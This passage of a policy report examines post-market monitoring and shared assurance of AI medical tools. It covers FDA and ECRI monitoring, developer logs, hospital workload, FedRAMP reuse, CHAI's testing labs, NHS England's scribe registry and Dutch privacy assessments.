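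The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) calls for monitoring standards for vendors that would set performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep customers informed. The association argued that hospitals struggle to find flaws in "black box" products, and that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff for continuing measurement. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring.

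This is persuasive for shared defects, which a vendor can look for across all its customers. But a vendor can't measure sensitivity without knowing which patients fell ill, and the association did not propose that its members supply this information. It did suggest adding fields to the FDA's reports, including one for differences between a tool's training data and its current patients, but that field would be useful only if somebody had measured the differences. Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to report known changes every quarter, but they accept that a tool's patients can change without the manufacturer knowing.

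The association also wanted the FDA to exempt clinical decision support from the standards. It reasonably noted that monitoring rules may be impractical for a tool that a hospital needs for only six months. The law already excludes "certain" decision support tools from the definition of a device, but the association extended its argument from those tools to decision support in general. Its complaint about black boxes applies to decision support too, and a hospital would have even less help with those products.

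Another federal safeguard is in doubt. Babic and colleagues describe a rule that requires label-like information about predictive decision support in certified health software. According to ECRI, a more recent proposal would remove over half of the certification criteria, including requirements on decision support. A small hospital could then lose this information and get no monitoring in its place.

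Device makers opposed new requirements. AdvaMed, their largest trade group to comment, wanted the FDA to rely on its existing quality rules and said no single approach would suit every AI device. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the Medical Device Manufacturers Association as saying that those rules cover customer feedback, complaints, products that fail to meet requirements, and improvement after sale. Olympus added that manufacturers already collect device logs.

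The advantage of existing rules is that companies know them and inspectors enforce them. But a complaints procedure starts only when somebody complains, so it misses anything that goes wrong on the ward before then. According to RAPS, complaint handling and feedback are also among the problems FDA inspectors have recorded most often under the new version of the rules. Logs are more promising because they don't depend on anyone suspecting a problem, but existing rules leave each manufacturer to decide what to look for in them.

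The manufacturers' association also suggested that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. Kopanitsa's results contradict this, because the intensive-care model that drifted was locked.

Patients wanted monitoring they could see. Andrea Downing, co-founder of the patients' rights group the Light Collective, asked the FDA to count burdens that standard measures leave out, such as extra appointments, delays and distress. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted patients to know when AI contributes to their care and when a developer updates the model.

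The practical case for this is that patients can report a failure only if they know a tool was involved, and they have spotted many of the scribe errors that doctors missed. Publication would also help a small hospital that has no data of its own. The risk is that raw counts would make the most conscientious reporters look worst and give companies a reason to report less. The FDA could reduce that risk by publishing rates, along with the number of patients each tool had scored, and by keeping reporters' identities confidential.

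### What the FDA has done since

A year later, the FDA had not turned these comments into a monitoring requirement. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, in which it again asked about monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). The paper received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as competing advice. In the paper, the FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) broadly supports this approach. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

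The most concrete step is the FDA's contract with ECRI to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December 2026. Two weeks earlier, ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work as helping to develop a way to evaluate devices over time, and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, adds that recruitment will run until March 2027 and that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards.

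If the 12 months start after recruitment ends, a full year's results can't arrive before spring 2028. ECRI would also have to recruit small rural hospitals deliberately to learn how tools fail there, because the hospitals that volunteer will probably have spare staff and well-kept data.

### What a developer can see without patient outcomes

If its contracts let it collect the right logs, a developer can watch how the deterioration tool behaves at every hospital without waiting for reports. It can do this even if it never learns which patients fell ill.

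| What the developer can log | What a change may reveal | What it still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs | A broken data feed or slower laboratory | How many patients the tool missed as a result |
| Typical input values | Different patients, or a change of units | Whether the tool works for the new patients |
| Share of patients flagged | An update that shifted the scores | Whether it flags the right patients |
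| Time until staff open an alert | Staff who have stopped paying attention | Whether a faster response would have helped |

The invented bug shows the advantage of looking across hospitals. Suppose the tool normally flags 15% of patients, and the update lowers this to 13%. A hospital with 170 patients a month would get about 22 alerts instead of 26, which nobody would notice. Across 400 such hospitals, the developer would see the rate fall by two percentage points among 68,000 patients, far more than chance could explain. It would see this within a month of the update, even if no hospital reported a problem.

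Problems at one hospital are harder to pick out. When nothing has changed, the chance that a hospital's monthly alerts will fall from 26 to 14 or fewer is well under 1%. But with 400 hospitals, two or three would show a fall that large every month by luck, and somebody would have to look into each one.

Some failures don't change the logs. In the example from Babic and colleagues, the device gives 100 patients the same 80% risk when only 30 are ill, and its scores could stay at 80% for years. Finding the error would require comparing the scores with patients' outcomes. For the deterioration tool, each hospital could send the developer a list of the patients who needed intensive care, about two patients a month. Together, 400 hospitals would provide 9,600 cases a year, enough to estimate the tool's overall sensitivity to within one percentage point. The estimate for any one hospital would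 still be based on only 24 cases.

### The work that stays with the hospital

Automated monitoring can show that blood results have stopped arriving, but someone at the hospital has to call the laboratory, repair the feed and tell the nurses not to trust the AI's scores in the meantime. Wang and Wang review what happened after hospitals introduced AI for tasks such as documentation and scheduling in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (2026). They point out that a dashboard cannot supply the staff time, vendor cooperation or authority needed to fix the problems it shows.

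Their best example comes from UW Health, an American health system that uses an ambient scribe. After a template change, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in its notes fell from 79% to 35%. UW Health noticed the drop through its dashboards and weekly review, then had to redesign the template, retrain staff and change how it introduced new users to the scribe. Vendor employees helped write the original account, but it is unflattering to the product. A clinic without a weekly review could have gone on filing wrong codes for months.

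A half-hour review each week takes 26 hours a year for one tool, but safety officers at the average NHS trust have about 19 hours a year in total for each tool. It is also not always clear who is responsible for the review. Wang and Wang cite interviews with 21 experts who described a "responsibility vacuum", in which organisations divided up monitoring and maintenance, did them inconsistently and undervalued them. Turning a tool off also takes work. NHS sites that had to remove an AI tool for chest X-rays reported a logistical burden, although only 21.4% of those surveyed replied.

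Schabacker advises that, before introducing a tool, hospitals decide who has the authority to intervene. Someone has to be able to override it immediately, suspend it across a unit and decide when it is safe to use again. A small hospital can do this without a data scientist, and it should name someone who works nights. If only a manager who works weekdays can suspend the deterioration tool, a data feed that fails on Friday evening could distort patients' scores until Monday.

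## Assurance done once for many deployers

One body can review a product for many deployers at once, but a small hospital still has to deal with its own broken data feeds. The table compares four attempts at shared review.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the shared reviewer checks | What each deployer still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal cloud reviews (FedRAMP) | The cloud provider, the agency that sponsors it and the taxpayer | Security controls | Authorises the service for its own use and monitors it |
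| First tester certified by the Coalition for Health AI | The AI developer | Accuracy on two medical schools' data | Tests the tool on its own patients |
| NHS England's registry of ambient scribes | Suppliers prepare the evidence and NHS England runs the registry | Whether the documents are complete | All assurance |
| Dutch education assessments | The cooperatives that commission them | Handling of personal data | Chooses the right settings and writes its own assessment |

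### How US agencies reuse a cloud security review

US federal agencies once vetted cloud services separately, even when they were buying the same one. In 2011 the government set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that agencies could share a review. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, describes the main route:

1. A cloud provider finds an agency that wants its service and will sponsor it.
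2. The provider writes a plan that explains how it meets federal security requirements.
3. An assessment firm hired by the provider tests the security controls, and the provider plans how to fix any weaknesses.
4. The agency reviews the results and, if it accepts the risk, authorises the service for its own use.
5. FedRAMP's office reviews the assessment and lists the service as authorised.

Other agencies can then rely on the same documents, but each must issue its own authorisation and keep monitoring the service.

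By April 2023, FedRAMP had authorised 300 services, and the 24 largest agencies had used those authorisations 1,478 times, or about five times per service. That was 60% more uses than in July 2019. A US bill cites an earlier count of more than 2,700 reuses of 239 providers' authorisations by late 2021, or about 11 per provider. The two counts cover different agencies, and one is per service while the other is per provider, so they don't show that reuse declined.

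Agencies do not always use FedRAMP, even though it is compulsory. Nine told the White House budget office that they were using cloud services without its authorisation. GAO's David Hinchman told Federal News Network that agencies' trust in each other's authorisations was not working as well as people would like.

### Does reuse save money?

Nearly all the sponsoring agencies' estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000 per service. Eight providers put their own costs at $12.4 million in total, or $1.55 million on average. These figures are rough because one provider counted only the assessment firm's $367,000 fee, while another's $3 million included staff and changes to its infrastructure.

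The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it spent $380,000 on each service it sponsored. GAO does not say what a later agency spends to read the documents and authorise the service. If it spends a fifth as much, or $76,000, each reuse saves $304,000, and about five reuses would cover the provider's $1.55 million. GAO's count implies about four reuses after the first agency, which is slightly too few, but 11 would be more than enough.

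The result depends heavily on the cost of a separate review. The Department of Health and Human Services estimated an average of only $69,000 for most of the services it costed. At that price, with the same assumption about local work, about 28 reuses would cover the provider's cost.

This comparison makes FedRAMP look worse than it is because it counts the provider's whole cost as extra. Without FedRAMP, the provider would still have spent some of that money satisfying each agency separately.

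### The queue and the redesign

FedRAMP (2025) wrote that in late 2024 it was "a program operating in crisis". Final authorisation was taking more than a year, nearly 90 services were waiting, and a new provider could expect the whole process to take two to three years. An AI developer might release several new versions in that time. The requirements had also led providers to build separate government versions of their products, which FedRAMP considered less effective and more expensive than the commercial ones.

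By September 2025, FedRAMP had cleared the backlog and cut its final review to under 30 days. It authorised 144 services in that financial year, compared with a little over 350 in the previous 13 years, and agencies issued 350 new authorisations that reused earlier reviews. FedRAMP sped up by moving nearly all its staff to the backlog and narrowing the final review. Reviewers focused on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate the risk themselves. Each agency may therefore have to do some of the work that the central review no longer does.

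A new route, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence. FedRAMP reports that it initially authorised 12 of 26 submissions in the first pilot and 8 of 14 in the second. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), 20x was due to open to providers generally in August 2026. FedRAMP will stop accepting new applicants on the old route in June 2027.

Under the new rules, providers are largely expected to define and justify their own security methods, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. This should suit products that change often, but it makes the review depend more on the provider's judgement. Outsiders will also find it harder to tell whether the redesign increases reuse, because FedRAMP stopped publishing its reuse figures in mid-2026.

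### A product too widely used to refuse

FedRAMP's review of Microsoft's GCC High, a set of cloud services for sensitive government data, shows how a shared check can fail. ProPublica reports that the Justice Department authorised GCC High in early 2020 and that FedRAMP then asked Microsoft for diagrams of how it encrypted data in transit. FedRAMP still did not have them after 480 hours of review and 18 technical meetings, and it ended the review in October 2023.

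A new team restarted the review in 2024. It got through only two of the many services in GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High that December, with a warning about unknown risks, largely because agencies were already using it, as FedRAMP's rules had allowed during the review. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions of the authorisation.

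According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, two assessment firms hired by Microsoft told FedRAMP in private that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, says that professional auditors have no inherent conflict of interest when the provider pays them. But FedRAMP had encouraged these firms to report concerns confidentially if they were unwilling to put them in official reports, so it evidently saw a risk.

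FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees, and the General Services Administration says FedRAMP's role is to give agencies the information to decide whether a service is secure enough, not to decide for them. ProPublica objects that agencies often lack the staff to do this, and gives the same warning about the AI tools that agencies are now buying. A thinly resourced agency would then still be unable to judge a product's security properly, as before FedRAMP, even though the product would carry a government authorisation.

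### The Coalition for Health AI's laboratories

FedRAMP reviews a product's security, but hospitals also need to know whether an AI tool is accurate. In late 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test accuracy. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reports that CHAI planned about 30 laboratories and a public registry of their results. The registry might have shown a rural hospital how a tool performed on patients like its own.

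CHAI's members included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and critics feared that large companies would control which products reached the market. Republican members of Congress warned the FDA against handing its work to a group that did not guarantee small companies a place in its governance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Laboratories at academic medical centres raised concerns about developers' intellectual property. In October 2024, CHAI's members were still discussing who the customers would be, who would pay, and how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest.

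Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes BeeKeeperAI, a software company that in May 2025 became the first tester CHAI certified. BeeKeeperAI offered to test heart-failure models on data from the medical schools at Mount Sinai and Morehouse. The developer would pay and could decide whether to publish the results. Mount Sinai was an investor in BeeKeeperAI, so it had a financial interest in the company attracting customers. CHAI required testers to disclose conflicts of interest, but that disclosure would not help a hospital if the developer kept a bad result private.

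BeeKeeperAI had no models to test when it opened. Its chief executive said another validation "could create waves" for companies that had already started to sell their products. Such a company has little reason to risk failing a test it paid for unless hospitals refuse to buy without one.

By then, CHAI had already abandoned the original plan. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, later called the laboratories a misstep and said hospitals were more interested in monitoring after deployment. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals had told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

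CHAI also lost political support. The US health department's deputy secretary called it a potential "cartel", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition. By February 2026, CHAI was turning its certification scheme into a broader partner programme and had asked companies to stop describing themselves as certified.

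The remaining projects are smaller. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for cardiovascular AI, and UMass Chan Medical School has one with MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. CHAI's national network collapsed before anyone could learn how many defects its laboratories would find, so its failure is mainly evidence about who would pay for such laboratories and who would trust them.

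### Registries of results and registries of documents

The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, a registry that collects the results of imaging tools from participating sites. It compares the tools' findings with radiologists' reports and lets each site compare itself with others. This suits radiology because a radiologist normally reports on every scan, so the comparison can be made without waiting to see which patients fall ill. However, if the radiologist saw the tool's finding first and accepted it, the report and the finding may match even though both are wrong. Each site also has to supply the data and investigate any poor results.

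NHS England's registry of ambient scribes collects documents from suppliers. It opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers and had 30 by October. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) lists what a supplier must submit, including the NHS's standard assessment for digital products, a document on accuracy and bias, evidence of benefit in the NHS, and a short video of each function. A central team checks that each submission is complete, gives feedback on the videos and shares the material with NHS buyers.

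A supplier can now submit its safety documents once, instead of sending them to each buyer that asks. But a complete set of documents doesn't show that the scribe writes accurate notes. A small general practice could also easily misunderstand what the registry means. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) says the registry "requires suppliers to comply with standards on clinical safety", but NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* tells buyers that all assurance and decision-making remains with them.

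The central team could add a real test with a modest amount of work. If it gave each of the 30 suppliers the same 20 recordings of simulated consultations, clinicians would have 600 notes to check, which would take 100 hours at ten minutes a note. Every practice in England could then see the results.

### How Dutch schools negotiated together

In the Netherlands, education bodies jointly assessed a product and used the results to get it changed. Two cooperatives did most of this work. SURF serves universities and other education and research institutions, and SIVON serves schools. Their assessments are about privacy, so they don't show whether the software helps anyone learn.

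Privacy Company, a consultancy, found eight high risks in Google Workspace for Education, a set of tools including email and shared documents. SURF and SIVON's *Update DPIA Report Google Workspace for Education* (2021) explains that Google's reasons for collecting data on how pupils used the service were vague, and that Google could change them at any time. Schools could not limit Google to purposes they had approved.

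In 2021, after the Dutch data protection authority intervened, Google committed to using key personal data only for an agreed list of purposes. According to Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021), the agreement averted possible enforcement by the authority. The cooperatives' leverage therefore came from possible enforcement as well as their members' buying power.

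They also checked that Google kept its promises. OCW's *Informeren Tweede Kamer over resultaten DPIA Google Workspace for Education* (2023), a briefing for the Dutch education minister, reports that Google delivered the agreed measures on 9 June 2023. SURF and SIVON concluded that the eight risks were no longer high, and the government's lawyer agreed. The result covered about 3,000 primary schools, 500 secondary schools and one university.

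The cooperatives' earlier check, in December 2022, produced five new findings, which the ministry took as evidence that assessment must be continuous. Privacy Company's *Special version of Chromebooks for Dutch education sector* (2024) describes how Google also built versions of its Chrome browser and operating system specifically for Dutch education. A single primary school would have been very unlikely to persuade Google to do this.

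Schools still had to choose the setting for school-age users, block extra services such as YouTube, and write their own privacy assessment, according to Privacy Company's *Verification research Google Workspace for Education*. SIVON supplies a model assessment to make writing one easier. One recommended measure, storing content in the EU, requires a paid version, so a school with little money might not get the full protection. Neither the ministry nor Privacy Company says how many schools completed these steps.

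### The Dutch assessment of Copilot

SURF has since applied the same method to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. *Balancing big tech demands, community & values* (Meulenkamp and Kappetijn, 2025) describes a team of ten at SURF, which has more than 120 members. The members choose which products the team assesses, and SURF publishes every assessment. This avoids two weaknesses of CHAI's first tester, where the vendor commissions the assessment and decides whether anyone sees it.

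In December 2024, SURF advised against using Copilot for now, according to VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024). Microsoft then made or promised changes that reduced the four high risks. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) rates two of them medium: inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers, and Microsoft's 18-month retention of some usage data. SURF decided that institutions could consider limited use if they took precautions.

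Microsoft's Kimmijser writes in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that a reassessment in May 2026 left the advice and the two medium risks unchanged. Google could resolve many of the schools' earlier concerns by changing its terms and settings, but Microsoft cannot make Copilot's answers accurate that way. Each institution still has to decide which tasks suit Copilot and monitor the quality of the results. SURF has asked institutions to send it copies of any complaints about inaccurate personal data, which could reveal patterns that no single school would see.

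### The UK National Commission's proposals

On 10 September 2026, the UK's National Commission, an independent body set up by the MHRA, recommended a shared responsibility model with separate duties for manufacturers, healthcare organisations, professionals and regulators. It hopes that stating both sides' risk controls in contracts will avoid leaving front-line staff with all the work after deployment.

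Several proposals would reduce the work for a small hospital. HTN reports that health departments would develop an "AI readiness toolbox" for introducing and using particular medical products. Hospitals would also share their safety controls and in return get access to a repository of other organisations' practice. A hospital installing the deterioration tool could start from another hospital's list of hazards, but would have to check which applied to its own wards. Hospitals with nothing to contribute yet would need an exception, since they need the repository most.

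The commission also recommends staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the "L-plates" on learner drivers' cars. Healthcare organisations with enough skill and staff would use a new product under close supervision and collect evidence to support fuller authorisation. These hospitals could find shared defects and some kinds of misuse before the product reached everyone else. They would be less likely to find the mismatches that affect small hospitals, because the rules would select well-resourced ones. The MHRA could reduce this problem by pairing each large hospital with a small one and paying for the extra staff.

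None of this is in force. When the commission reported, the government and the MHRA said they would consider the recommendations carefully. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) promises a separate cross-government response but gives no date.

### How much local work a shared review saves

Figures from hospitals give a rough idea of how much time a shared review could save. Stanford's audit took about 58 hours per model, and a weekly half-hour review takes 26 hours a year. If 100 hospitals each did both for the deterioration tool, they would spend 8,400 hours in the first year.

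Suppose a shared laboratory spends 580 hours on its audit, ten times as long as Stanford did. Each hospital spends 15 hours on a short silent trial to count alerts and missing inputs, and keeps its weekly review. The total falls to 4,680 hours, a saving of 44%. The shared audit would save nothing in a second year with no new version to audit, because each hospital would still need its 26 hours of monitoring.

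### When everyone relies on the same review

If a shared review misses a defect, every hospital that relies on it is exposed. The hypothetical upstream check in the first section found 80% of shared defects. If 100 hospitals relied on a review like that and did no checks of their own, one in five shared defects would reach all of them.

A seal of approval may well encourage hospitals to stop checking. GCC High spread to other federal agencies partly because they took the Justice Department's authorisation as a sign that the product met federal standards. But Hinchman's comment suggests that some agencies trust shared reviews too little and repeat the work. Under a preview of FedRAMP's 2026 rules (FedRAMP, 2026), agencies must notify FedRAMP whenever they ask an authorised provider for extra information. This may discourage needless requests, but it also makes it slightly harder for agencies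 to look further when they have good reason to.

A few hospitals that keep testing can protect the rest. Suppose five of the 100 continue, and each has a 40% chance of finding a shared defect, the rate used in the first section for a completed site check. If their chances are independent, at least one will find a given defect 92% of the time. If they report what they find and the developer fixes it, the share of defects that escape falls from 20% to less than 2%. In practice more would escape, because the hospitals' chances are not fully independent.
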